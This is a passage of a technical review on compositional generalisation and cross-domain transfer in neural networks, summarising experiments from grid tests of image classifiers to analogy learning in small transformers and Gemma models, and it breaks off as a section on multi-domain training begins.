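Changing the scoring can show whether a jump in performance is an artefact, and repeating runs can show how much depends on chance. Training for longer helps to distinguish a small model that is limited by its size from one that is only learning slowly, which should keep improving. The biographies that a model had still not learned after 3,000 repetitions are strong evidence of a size limit, at least for that mixture of data.

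Varying the gaps between examples can separate the effects of forgetting from those of limited capacity. If only capacity and overall frequency mattered, as in the theories of Gu and Michaud and their colleagues, the gaps would make no difference. But Huang and colleagues found that long gaps made learning worse. Forgetting might also explain why, in Gu and colleagues' experiment, the training needed to learn the biographies grew at least exponentially as their share of the data fell. That experiment did not vary the gaps, so it cannot show whether forgetting was the cause.

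A network can also fail because it has not found which parts of the input to combine. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tested this with two versions of the same model, saved just before and just after an ability appeared. When the researchers copied the later version's attention patterns, which determine the preceding tokens that a model draws on, into the earlier version, it gained most of the ability. In an artificial task, each output depended on three of 16 binary inputs, and a small network learned one output at a time in sudden steps. When the researchers directed its attention to the correct inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so the network had enough capacity from the start.

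In those experiments, once attention heads, which each select tokens in their own way, reached a minimum size, adding more heads helped more than widening them. The larger OLMo models had wider representations, and most also had more heads, so Huang and colleagues' results do not show how much each contributed. Having too few heads is a less likely explanation for failures on the comparison task, since its two inputs are always adjacent.

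Some tasks also need more layers. Zhao and colleagues trained one-layer networks that could add numbers of the lengths used in training, but none could add longer ones, however wide the layer was.

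## Which combinations must be seen in training

A larger network can learn a task that appears only a few times in its training data, but some combinations never appear. No dataset can cover every combination, because 100 colours, 100 shapes and 100 textures already make a million. Even LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, rarely or never includes pairs such as "melted apple". It therefore matters which combinations a network must see in training to handle the rest.

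### The grid test

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh arrange the combinations of two features in a grid, for example with colours as rows and shapes as columns. If each feature has n values, the grid has n² cells. The training images cover k cells in every row and every column, and the other n(n − k) cells form the test set. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, a network trains on eight combinations and is tested on the other eight.

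The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, from random starting weights to name both features of a single object. From each training run, they kept the version that scored best on the held-out combinations, which biases their results upward.

The drops in accuracy of 27 to 95% came from small grids, with three values per feature and two combinations per value. The networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their errors on new ones varied by feature. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78%. Yet in every dataset, accuracy on at least one feature fell by only 3 to 17%. One likely explanation is that the networks learned the easier feature properly and used it as a clue to the harder one.

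More images of the same combinations did not help. The researchers quadrupled the number of images while keeping one combination per value, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. That version of the test was almost bound to fail, because each colour appeared with only one shape, as in a training set of red circles and blue squares. A fairer version used photographs of real objects and two combinations per value, and extra images again did not help.

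Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. A network trained on 60,000 images of coloured digits, with each digit shown in four of the ten colours, was 66% accurate on the digit-colour pairs it had not seen. A network trained on the same number of images, but with eight colours per digit, was 95% accurate.

Adding values to each feature also helped, even when k stayed the same and so the training images covered a smaller share of the grid. With k = 2, they cover 6 of 9 cells when each feature has three values, but only 20 of 100 when each has ten. The share of combinations seen in training is therefore a poor guide by itself.

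*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar effect for robots that learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robots always trained on a third of the possible commands. They succeeded at 85.1% of the new commands with 17 words, but 29% with 11 words. The larger vocabulary also gave them about 60 training commands instead of 16, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more words from that of more commands. The grids have the same problem, because adding values at a fixed k also adds cells.

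Passing a grid test does not prove that a network represents the features separately. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) argues that networks can pass tests on new kinds of input by learning the statistics of one task, without using a compositional strategy. Researchers therefore also examine the networks' internal representations.

### Working out the missing cells

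Uselis and colleagues saw the networks' representations change in three phases as training covered more of the grid of feature combinations. They trained a linear probe on every combination, measured how well it could read each feature, and compared this with the network's own accuracy on combinations left out of the network's training.

| Combinations in training | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
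|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | Below 80% | Chance |
| 25 to 75% | About 100% | 60 to 80% |
| More than 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features were readable, but the network often failed to use them correctly in a new pairing. The representations became strongly linear only in the last phase, meaning that the vector for a red square was close to the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square.

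A perfectly linear representation makes it possible to work out unseen combinations from very few examples. Suppose the vectors for red, blue and green are r, b and g, and those for circle, square and triangle are c, s and t. With two combinations per value, the average activations for the training images give six sums:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | r + c | r + s | held out |
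| Blue | held out | b + s | b + t |
| Green | g + c | held out | g + t |

To find the vector for a red triangle, start with the red square, subtract the blue square and add the blue triangle:

(r + s) − (b + s) + (b + t) = r + t

The blue circle is (b + s) − (r + s) + (r + c), and the green square is (g + c) − (r + c) + (r + s). The same method fills in the missing combinations in any larger grid that has this staggered pattern, so two combinations per value are enough, however many values there are.

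The published proof solves for all six vectors by treating the six sums as independent equations. They are not independent, because the red circle, blue square and green triangle add up to the same total as the other three. Adding any vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves every sum unchanged, including the unseen ones, so the error does not affect the result. Requiring the three colour vectors to add up to zero, as the paper does elsewhere, would also make the six vectors unique.

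A classifier then has to separate the colour part of each sum from the shape part. The proof assumes that the vectors for both features together span 2n − 1 dimensions. This is five dimensions for this grid but 119 for a dataset with 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, so a representation can have too few dimensions for the method to work.

Which combinations appear in training matters as well as how many. Suppose a network sees red and blue only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars. Every value appears in two combinations, but adding and subtracting those combinations can never produce a red triangle. If the two groups are different domains, more data from within each domain will not help. In a perfectly linear representation, one cross-domain example, such as a red triangle, is enough to derive the other seven cross-domain pairs.

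These calculations describe what someone could recover from a representation that is already linear. The networks developed such a representation only after seeing more than three quarters of the combinations, so the proof does not mean that two combinations per value are enough for a network to learn from. The tests also presented only one object at a time, which avoids the binding problem.

Networks already trained on very large datasets come closer to the ideal. Uselis and colleagues used two combinations per value to calculate feature vectors for CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. With these vectors, they could identify some features, such as colour or orientation, in new combinations with more than 90% accuracy, but no model was accurate on everything. Small classifiers trained on the models' activations also needed broad coverage. On a dataset of irregular coloured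 shapes, the accuracy of a classifier using a large DINO model rose from 70% to 95% as coverage rose from 25% to 93%.

### What scale can add

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They find that simply scaling data and model size lets standard networks handle new combinations if the training data sufficiently cover the space of possible tasks. The paper's first version had a bolder title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

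That condition removes most of the conflict. Uselis and colleagues increased the number of images while keeping the combinations fixed, and Redhardt and colleagues do not claim that this would be enough. In practice, larger datasets often cover more combinations. If each image shows one of 100 equally likely combinations at random, 100 images cover about 63 of them and 300 images cover about 95.

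The two papers' findings could still conflict on whether a much larger network needs fewer combinations. Uselis and colleagues also tested vision transformers, but only at widths of 384 and 512 and with four to eight layers. They report that none of these networks beat ResNet-50 on unseen combinations, although on one grid of coloured digits in their results, a transformer scored 71% and ResNet-50 scored 66%. The range of widths is too narrow to show what a large increase would do.

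The papers agree more about the internal structure of successful networks. Redhardt and colleagues find that when networks succeed, a linear readout can recover the parts of a task from their hidden activations. A measure based on this also correlates with image generators' failures to combine familiar concepts. But the middle phase of the grid experiments shows that networks can have readable features and still fail.

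Earlier work on language also found that more data helped but didn't solve the problem. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, trained networks to turn questions about films into database queries. They kept the individual grammar rules about equally common in training and testing but changed how the rules combined. With training sets of up to nearly 900,000 examples, even a moderate difference in the combinations raised the error rate about tenfold. But errors on the new combinations were still falling at training-set sizes where errors on familiar ones had levelled off.

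Those experiments kept the size of the network fixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues that varied model size in a similar task. When they fine-tuned language models (trained them further on the task), larger models were generally no better at new combinations and sometimes worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. The effect of size can therefore depend on how a model learns the task. These models are several generations old, so we can infer little from the results about what current ones can do.

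### Near combinations first

Networks learn some unseen combinations in a grid of features earlier in training than others. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators on objects that varied in shape, colour and size, with two options for each. The training images showed one starting combination, such as a large red circle, and three others that each changed one feature. Of the four remaining combinations, three differed from their nearest training example in one feature, and the fourth, in this example a small blue triangle, differed in two.

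The generators first learned the combinations seen in training, then those that differed from a training combination by one feature, and finally the small blue triangle. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the data, but most objects stayed red until about the tenth. Blue began to appear in the combinations that differed by one feature around the twentieth pass, and in the small blue triangle around the fortieth, when the triangle's score rose suddenly.

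Okawa and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to the way probabilities multiply. If a generator gets shape, colour and size each right half the time, independently, it gets all three right with probability 0.5³, or about 0.13. If it gets each right 90% of the time, the probability is 0.73. The same effect can produce a sharp gain on a task that needs many correct readings.

They also give a simple model of the timing. If a network has a probability p of acquiring each skill at each step, and never loses one, the probability that it has all n skills after t steps is

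P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, one skill reaches a probability of 90% after 230 steps. Three skills together take 335 steps and ten take 454. Combining ten skills takes only about twice as long as learning one, though the probability stays near zero for longer before it rises. The model leaves out forgetting, which can prevent a narrow network from ever learning a rare skill.

The experiment is weaker evidence for multiplication than it may seem. Okawa and colleagues defined the score for a combination as the product of three probabilities, one from each of three probes, so it was multiplicative by construction. The separate curves also show that colour was learned late, which kept the joint score low. Still, a product is a reasonable score for this task, since a small red triangle is the wrong answer even if its shape and size are correct.

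In a harder version, the code for "small" appeared in training only with triangles. When the researchers then asked for small circles, the generator drew small triangles. The four training combinations were enough to calculate one starting vector and the effect of changing each feature, so a network with a linear representation, which adds features together, would have drawn small circles. This generator had learned a different rule that fitted the same images. Further training on a missing combination did not fix the error, and in some cases it overwrote what the generator had already learned.

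### Abilities that prompts do not reveal

Park and colleagues followed up in 2024 with the experiment on small blue circles, in which the ability could be found inside the generator about 2,000 updates before ordinary requests worked. They also found that the order in which the generator learned features depended on how much each feature changed the image. Stronger contrast between red and blue made colour easier to learn, and a larger difference in size made size easier to learn.

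The generator's output turned away from the training classes and towards the correct combination at about the same time as interventions on its activations began to work. Before then, neither strengthening "blue" inside the network nor exaggerating the colour in the request produced the right image, so the interventions probably did not supply the missing ability themselves.

To find out what changed later in training, Park and colleagues took the part of a fully trained generator that processes requests and placed it in earlier versions of the same generator. Versions from about the point when the other interventions began to work could then draw the new combination. The last stage of training therefore seems to have mainly connected requests to abilities the network already had.

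A generator may never learn to produce a combination on request, even when it is capable of producing it. In a test with photographs of celebrities, a generator still did not respond correctly to ordinary requests for a woman with a hat after two million updates, although interventions inside the network produced such images from about 500,000 updates. The wording of captions can also interfere. When researchers removed the word "red" from some captions of red triangles, the generator began to treat red as part of being a triangle. The more captions they changed, the longer it took to learn to draw a blue triangle. When they changed all of them, it drew red triangles when asked for blue ones.

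Most of these experiments used simple images and small generators. The claim that generative models in general have such hidden abilities is presented as a hypothesis.

### Combinations that addition cannot reach

Some learners cannot learn certain tasks even when every feature appears many times in the training data. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) prove this for kernel models, whose internal representation stays fixed while training adjusts only the final readout. Very wide networks can behave almost like kernel models because their internal features change little during training, so this limit can become more relevant as width increases.

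The proof assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many features they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. For a pair of features seen in training, the model's output is

f(red) + f(square) + f(red and square)

A term specific to the combination of red and square lets the model memorize any answer for red squares. If the model never saw a red square in training, it hasn't learned that term, and its output is only the sum of the separate terms for red and square, f(red) + f(square).

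Seeing each feature in some training combinations is enough when each feature contributes a fixed amount to the answer, but not when the answer depends on how the features relate. Suppose items A, B and C belong to one hidden group, D, E and F belong to another, and the model has to predict whether two items are in the same group. It should give positive scores to the unseen pairs A–C and D–F, and negative scores to A–F and D–C. But if each score is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, the scores for A–C and D–F have the same total as the scores for A–F and D–C. The four scores therefore cannot all have the right sign, however much the model has learned about the groups from other pairs.

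A model that adds one value for each item can put two items in order. If the first item's value is its rank and the second's is minus its rank, the sign of their sum shows which ranks higher.

With three features, the model can also use any pairs of features it has seen together. Suppose one feature is an instruction that determines whether colour or shape decides the answer. The model can learn what each colour means under the colour instruction and what each shape means under the shape instruction, then handle a new pairing of colour and shape. But it can't learn what a colour means under the colour instruction if the two never appeared together. For this kind of learner, training has to include the combinations in which one feature changes what another means.

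Even when addition is enough, the model may learn the wrong sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a memorization leak, in which the model stores part of each training answer in the term for the exact pair. That part is missing on a new pair. In a task where the model adds two hidden numbers, its answers for new pairs shrink by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the representation encodes a single feature, and reaches its maximum of ½ when the representation encodes no pairs. The training data contain every pair that includes at least one of p chosen numbers. For numbers from −4 to 4, if training includes every pair with a zero and S is 0.4, then m is 2/3, so the model gives 3 + 4 as about 4.7 instead of 7. If training also includes every pair with a 1 or a −1, the model's answer rises to 6.

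Models can also fail by learning a shortcut. In the hardest version of the task with instructions, the instruction alone predicted the answer for two thirds of the training examples. Many models relied on the instruction alone and failed on every held-out combination. Holding out fewer combinations made the shortcut less reliable, and more models learned the correct rule.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both problems in trained image networks, including vision transformers. The networks' sums shrank towards zero, though less so with larger training sets. On the hardest instruction task, the networks did worse than chance. But addition can solve all of these tasks, so the results do not show whether the networks share the kernel models' stricter limit. A network that changes its internal features during training may escape that limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models.

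### When success is guaranteed

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, presents a theorem with three conditions for guaranteeing correct answers on every unseen combination. The network's parts must follow the steps of the task, each part must give different outputs for different intermediate results, and each part must give only one output for each result.

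Li gives an example with three binary inputs, where the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first of two steps checks whether inputs one and two differ, and the second checks whether that result differs from input three. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs, leaving out 100 and 110.

Suppose one part of the network receives the first two bits of the input and passes "same" or "different" to a second part, which also receives the third bit. On the new input 100, the first part receives 1 and 0, as it did for 101 in training, and returns "different". The second part then receives "different" and 0, as it did for 010 in training, and returns the correct answer, 1. Each part therefore receives a combination it was trained on, even though the input as a whole is new. The general proof applies the same reasoning to each part in turn.

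The third condition matters because if the first part used separate outputs for "0 then 1" and "1 then 0", the second part would receive an unfamiliar pair on input 100. Without the training examples 001 and 011, the correct answer always equals the second input, so the network can fit the training data without comparing the first two inputs. Li trained 25 networks that met all three conditions, and they answered both held-out inputs correctly. When Li removed any one condition, the networks got both wrong in every run.

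Li verified the theorem with Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, but this does not show that the theorem's assumptions are realistic. The claim that the conditions are necessary depends on the assumption that success can be proved only if every part has already seen the inputs it receives in the test, or if something equivalent holds. A network that breaks the conditions may still answer correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

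According to Li's summary, Mahajan and colleagues proved in 2025 that certain additive models can handle new combinations within the "discrete affine hull" of the training set. These are the combinations that can be reached by adding and subtracting ones seen in training, like the red triangle in the 3 by 3 grid. Jarvis and colleagues showed in 2023 that dividing a network into modules is not enough to handle new combinations unless the data have a matching structure.

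Li's conditions are hard to check in a large network. A researcher would have to know the correct steps of the task, find the parts of the network that carry them out, and show that each part has exactly one output for each intermediate result. Activations rarely repeat exactly, so Li counts two as equal if they are indistinguishable in practice, which the researcher would also have to test. Li acknowledges that for open-ended tasks, even identifying the correct steps reliably is difficult.

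## How structure learned in one domain reaches another

To draw a red square, a network has to combine two features it has already seen in other combinations. Carrying a structure from one domain to another can be harder, because the domains may have no items in common. Suppose Angela has the same place in an Italian family as Jennifer has in an English one. A network that knows Jennifer's father is Andrew could work out who Angela's father is if it had learned that the two families have the same structure, but it would have to learn this from families with no members in common.

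### Two families with the same tree

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian. Each family had 12 members, with the same pattern of marriages and children. There were 52 facts about each family, such as "Jennifer, father, Andrew". The network received a person and a relationship, and had to name the other person.

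Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't show that Jennifer was like Angela or anyone else. The network had to turn each name into a pattern of activity across a small group of hidden units before it could combine the name with a relationship. Useful patterns make general rules easy to express. Suppose one unit is active for older people and another for relationships between people of the same age, such as "husband". A later unit that detects both can predict that the answer is an older person. Hinton calls this a micro-inference. It helps with many facts in both families, so it is more useful than a unit that memorizes a single fact.

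Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017) report in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* that Hinton's network came to represent people in the same position in the two family trees with similar patterns, and that it could correctly infer facts it had not been taught. Fermat's Library's notes on *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* explain why simple correlations between names would not be enough to infer these facts. If training leaves out the fact about Angela's father, Angela's name appears only with other answers, so correlations would favour those answers over the right one.

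Hinton used the same input units for relationships such as "father" in both family trees, so the network had a direct link between the two domains.

### How training finds an analogy

Lampinen and colleagues removed this link in a much smaller task. Their network received a letter and had to report which letters it can follow. R can follow P and D, as in "draw", and L can follow P and S. Likewise, the Greek letter ρ can follow π and δ, and λ can follow π and σ. The two alphabets shared no inputs or outputs.

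The network can solve this task with only two hidden numbers. Let x be 1 for R and ρ and −1 for L and λ, and let y be 1 for Latin letters and −1 for Greek ones. Suitable weights then give these outputs before the ReLU:

| Input | P = y | D = (x + y)/2 | S = (y − x)/2 | π = −y | δ = (x − y)/2 | σ = −(x + y)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
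| ρ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| λ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which leaves the correct answers. Both alphabets use x, so the analogy lets the network use one fewer dimension. Without the ReLU, the network needs at least three hidden numbers, because nothing removes the unwanted outputs in the other alphabet.

The networks in the main experiment had four hidden units, enough to learn the alphabets separately, yet about 75% of them learned shared structure. Lampinen and colleagues explain this by the order of learning. The networks first learned how common each output was, and then which outputs belonged to which alphabet. At that point they gave D and S a value of 0.5 each for both R and L, and did the same with the Greek letters.

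Sharing then lowers the error even if it causes some confusion. Suppose that, for input R, a change moves the values for D and S from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 but adds errors of 0.1 to two Greek outputs. The total squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.34. A hidden unit that happens to respond more to R than to L, and more to ρ than to λ, therefore becomes useful in both alphabets. As the error shrinks, the confusion matters more. A network without the ReLU eventually has to remove the confusion and loses the analogy, but a network with the ReLU can keep the analogy by pushing the unwanted outputs below zero.

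Lampinen and colleagues also repeated the family-tree experiment with separate input units for the English and Italian relationships. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 12 units and different starting weights. In every network, at least one component of the connections from the inputs treated corresponding members of the two families alike more than chance would explain. By chance alone, about 54% of the networks would have had no such component. The networks also matched the families in mirror image about as often, because the tree looks the same if its left and right sides and all the genders are swapped. This analysis measured shared structure inside the networks and did not test whether they could use it to answer new questions.

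### A race between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) explains mathematically why training favours shared structure. Suppose a network receives items as photographs, drawings or descriptions, and must report their properties in one of several output formats. An item's properties are the same however it is presented or reported. The network is trained on only some pairings of input domain and output format, and tested on the others.

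In the simplest version, each stage of processing has a single weight. An input passes through a weight a that belongs to its domain, a hidden weight h, and a weight c that belongs to the output domain. The output is the input multiplied by cha. If the correct multiplier is s, the loss on one example is ½(s − cha)², and training changes the hidden weight at the rate

dh/dt = q·ac(s − cha)

where q is the fraction of training examples that use that weight. The same rule holds for a and c, with the other two weights in place of ac.

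Suppose there are M input domains and M output domains, and each input domain trains with K of the outputs. A pathway private to one pairing receives updates from only 1/(KM) of the examples. In a fully shared pathway, the hidden weight receives updates from every example, and each input or output weight from 1/M of them. If all the weights start at the same very small value u₀, solving these equations gives the following times for each pathway to learn, in units of 1/(su₀):

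| Domains on each side (M) | Outputs trained per input (K) | Private pathway | Shared pathway | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 4.2 | 9.6 times |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 4.2 | 24 times |

Learning speed matters because pathways in the same network add their outputs, and every update is proportional to the remaining error. Once the shared pathway has removed the error, the private ones stop growing. The shared feature for squares in drawings and descriptions had a higher utility than two separate ones, and here sharing also makes a feature faster to learn.

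The shared solution can handle pairings that never occurred in training. If the network has learned to convert photographs into the shared hidden code, and has learned from drawings to produce French from that code, it can produce French from a photograph. A separate pathway from photographs to French would have received no updates, because the two were never paired in training.

Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with seven input and seven output domains, and trained each input domain with four of the outputs. The network learned the 28 trained pairings and also made no errors on the other 21. In simulations with ten domains on each side, the network reliably came to rely on the shared pathway when each input domain was trained with at least about four of the ten outputs. With fewer, the shared pathway's advantage was too small, and errors on untrained pairings were large.

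A similar threshold appeared with real images. The researchers made 10,000 tasks from handwritten digits by combining 100 rotations of the images with 100 ways of rearranging the labels. Accuracy on untrained tasks caught up with accuracy on trained ones when training covered about 40% of the combinations. They found the same with 1,600 tasks made from small colour photographs. The 40% figure was measured in these experiments, not derived from the equations. Reaching it still meant training on 4,000 of the digit tasks.

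The result also depends on small starting weights. Networks that started with large weights learned every trained pairing but failed on the untrained ones. Like the kernel models that Lippl and Stachenfeld studied, these networks hardly changed their hidden representations, so each domain kept its own code.

### What the gates leave out

The networks in this theory have gates that switch groups of neurons and connections on or off. For each input, the experimenters open the gates for the right input and output pathways and close the rest, so the network doesn't have to learn which domain an input comes from or where to send the result. A pairing of input and output pathways that the network wasn't trained on works only if someone sets its gates correctly.

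An ordinary network has to learn this routing as well. Saxe and colleagues made one direct comparison, on a task where the network must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. In all ten runs, the loss of an ordinary ReLU network closely followed the loss predicted for a network with gates. But they chose the gates to suit the task, which involved no transfer between domains.

The letter networks are better evidence because they had no gates and about three quarters still learned the shared structure, though they were tiny. Lampinen and colleagues point to a larger example, a translation system by Johnson and colleagues (2016) that trained on many pairs of languages and could then translate between pairs absent from its training. This is similar to the untrained pairings in the theory, but it does not show that a race between pathways produced the result.

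### Analogies in a small transformer

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between domains in transformers, the design behind most current language models. They invented two domains, A and B, with ten items each. They gave each ordered pair of items in A a relation drawn at random from 10,000 labels, and gave the corresponding pair in B the same relation. For example, if A1 had relation r to A2, then B1 had relation r to B2.

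The training data also included direct statements of correspondence, such as "A1 f B1", where f is a special token meaning "corresponds to". The researchers withheld 10% of these statements and tested whether the model could complete them. To do so, the model had to identify an item in B from its relations to other items. For comparison, they also withheld 10% of a set of two-hop facts, which chain two relations within a domain.

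Their standard model had one layer, one attention head and a width of 128. It first learned the training facts, then the withheld two-hop facts, and only later the withheld correspondences. Each domain had ten items, so 10% of the correspondences is a single statement, and the researchers averaged results over only three seeds. Small differences between settings therefore mean little, but some settings kept the model from learning the analogy at all.

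The number of relation labels mattered a great deal. With only 100 labels, the model never learned to complete the withheld correspondences, probably because a repeated label does less to identify an item. With 10,000 labels, about 99% of the facts in a domain have a label that occurs nowhere else in that domain, but with 100 labels only about 43% do. The standard task therefore gives the model a lot of help. Although the items in the two domains are different, a label that occurs exactly once in each domain is a strong clue to which pairs correspond.

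Other changes to the data had similar effects:

- With more items in each domain, the analogy took much longer to appear, relative to the two-hop facts.
- When the researchers withheld 90% of the correspondences, the model could not complete them.
- When they removed many of the relations within each domain, the model still answered two-hop questions but lost the analogy.
- When they replaced some relations in B with random ones, accuracy fell steadily as the domains became less alike.

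*Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (2019) similarly found that, for networks trained on raw images, the choice of data and how it was presented mattered more than an elaborate network design.

Training settings also affected whether and when the analogy appeared. It appeared sooner with moderate weight decay (0.01 or 0.1) than with none. At 1.0 it never appeared, although the model still learned the two-hop facts. Larger batches helped, but a high learning rate prevented the model from learning the analogy reliably.

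Wider models did steadily better on two-hop facts, but not on analogies. Models of width 64 almost never learned the analogy. Those of width 128 or 256 were more likely to, but success became less likely again at width 512. Deeper models also did worse at first, until the researchers found learning rates that worked well. They report this check only for depth, so the poor result at width 512 may also come from an unsuitable learning rate. Even so, adding width without adjusting anything else can make transfer less likely. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to fit the training data without lining up the two domains. Similarly, in the letter task, a network with two hidden units had to use the analogy, while one with four did not have to.

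A model can also lose an analogy after learning it. With 1,000 relation labels and no weight decay, the model learned to complete the withheld correspondences, then gradually got worse at them as training continued. Its representations of the two domains moved apart at the same time.

### Aligned shapes and a learned step

The model's method has two parts, according to Minegishi and colleagues. Each item has a vector, and training on the relations arranges the vectors of A and B in similar shapes. The model then learns a single step that leads from any item in A to its counterpart in B:

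vector of counterpart ≈ vector of item + f

Suppose three items in A lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their counterparts in B lie at (5, 2), (6, 2) and (5, 3). Two known pairs are enough to determine that f is (5, 2). Adding f to the third item of A gives (5, 3), the position of its counterpart. This works only if the relations have already put the third item of B in the right place. The arithmetic is the same as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", but applied to whole domains.

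The researchers tracked both parts during training. They measured alignment with the Dirichlet energy, here the sum of the squared distances between corresponding items. It fell substantially before the model began to answer correctly. Attention from f to the item before it also rose early, which allowed the model to bring the two vectors together. The direction of f became more similar to the direction from items to their counterparts at about the same time as the answers improved.

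Dirichlet energy is an imperfect measure of alignment. In the flat-sheet example, the two shapes match exactly, yet each pair adds 5² + 2² = 29 to the total. Shrinking every vector would lower the energy without improving the match. The direction of f is better evidence because it tests the addition directly. But both measures provide only correlational evidence, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not confirmed the mechanism by altering the representations and checking whether the answers change.

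They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2, a family of openly available language models from Google. In the prompt, item 1 had relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3, while item 6 had relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. Given that 1 corresponded to 6, the model had to supply the item corresponding to 3. The version with 2 billion weights assigned a probability of 74% to the correct answer, 7.

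In this model and a version with 9 billion weights, corresponding items moved closer together in the later layers as the probability of the correct answer rose. The small transformer developed this alignment during training, while Gemma developed it across layers within a single forward pass. Minegishi and colleagues found similar trends in Llama models, and in Gemma on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

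In the 2-billion-weight model, this ability depended heavily on how the prompt was written. When the researchers used the symbols from their artificial task to write the relations and the correspondence, the probability of the correct answer fell to 27%, and the model gave 6 a higher probability. When they removed the brackets and letters that marked the items, the probability of the correct answer fell to 9%. A model may therefore be able to transfer a structure but still fail because of how a prompt presents the items.

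### When one feature keeps out another

The shared pathway comes to dominate because it removes the error before the pathways private to each domain can grow. The same process can stop a network from learning a feature that another domain will need, because training strengthens whichever features reduce the current error soonest, and these are not always the ones that transfer best.

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that training on a broad mixture of tasks can leave out features that some of those tasks require. They give an example with two features, p and q, and four kinds of input:

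| p | q | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| −1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | −1 | no |

No weighted sum of p and q with a single threshold classifies all four kinds of input correctly. The best choice gets the rarest kind wrong and uses one feature to classify the other three. For example, if the rarest kind has p = −1, the network can answer "yes" when p is above ½, without using q.

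Now suppose a later task contains both kinds of "yes" input and only the "no" input with q = 1, and that this "no" input makes up half the examples. A threshold on q would classify every example correctly, but a new readout given only p can reach at most 75% accuracy, because the "no" inputs lie between the two kinds of "yes". The network did not keep q, even though the later task was part of the original mixture. This example relies on a very restricted network, since one that could compute p² would classify all four kinds of input correctly with a single feature.

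Experiments with image classifiers suggest that real networks also leave out useful features. Yang and colleagues draw on earlier work by Zhang and Bottou, who trained four copies of ResNet-50 from different random seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Zhang and Bottou joined the four sets of activations and trained only a linear readout for each new dataset. For comparison, they did the same with one wider network that had about as many weights as the four copies combined.

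| Network | Weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist (species) | CIFAR-100 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One wider network | 93.9 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

The wider network was better than the single ResNet-50 at the task it was trained on, but slightly worse on both new datasets. The four copies did much better on the new datasets, which suggests that each had learned a different selection of features. On ImageNet these selections were nearly interchangeable, so a single network would have gained little by learning them all.

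Yang and colleagues then kept the total training roughly fixed. Five networks trained for 80,000 updates each reached 46.2% on iNaturalist when joined, compared with 33.7% for one network trained for 450,000 updates. The single network was slightly better on ImageNet, at 78.4% against 77.8%. The joined networks also gave the readout five times as many activations, so the variety of their features may not explain the whole gain on iNaturalist.

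A misleading feature can do similar damage. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, training images combined handwritten digits with small photographs, and an easy but unreliable feature agreed with the correct label 99% of the time. When researchers later retrained the readout on balanced data, where that feature didn't help, accuracy reached 81%, compared with 90% for a network trained on balanced data from the start. The original network had learned some of the reliable features, but apparently not all of them.

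Yang and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot solve this problem, but their evidence is too narrow for such a general claim. Most of it comes from image classifiers and from tests that retrain only the readout. They argue that further training of the whole network would have much the same limits, because its weights usually stay close to their starting values. This approximation fails if the new training is long enough, or the new dataset large enough, for the network to learn the missing features.

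## Whether languages, images and code help each other in one model

Most of the networks that transferred structure between domains were small, and researchers had designed the domains to share that structure. Large models learn from many languages, computer code and often images and speech, where any common structure is much harder to see. Whether these domains help one another depends partly on what a researcher holds fixed in the comparison.

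### Measuring help and competition

Suppose a model has N weights, and there are two collections of data, D₁ from one domain and D₂ from another. The help that the first domain gets from the second is

help = L₁(N, D₁) − L₁(N, D₁ and D₂)

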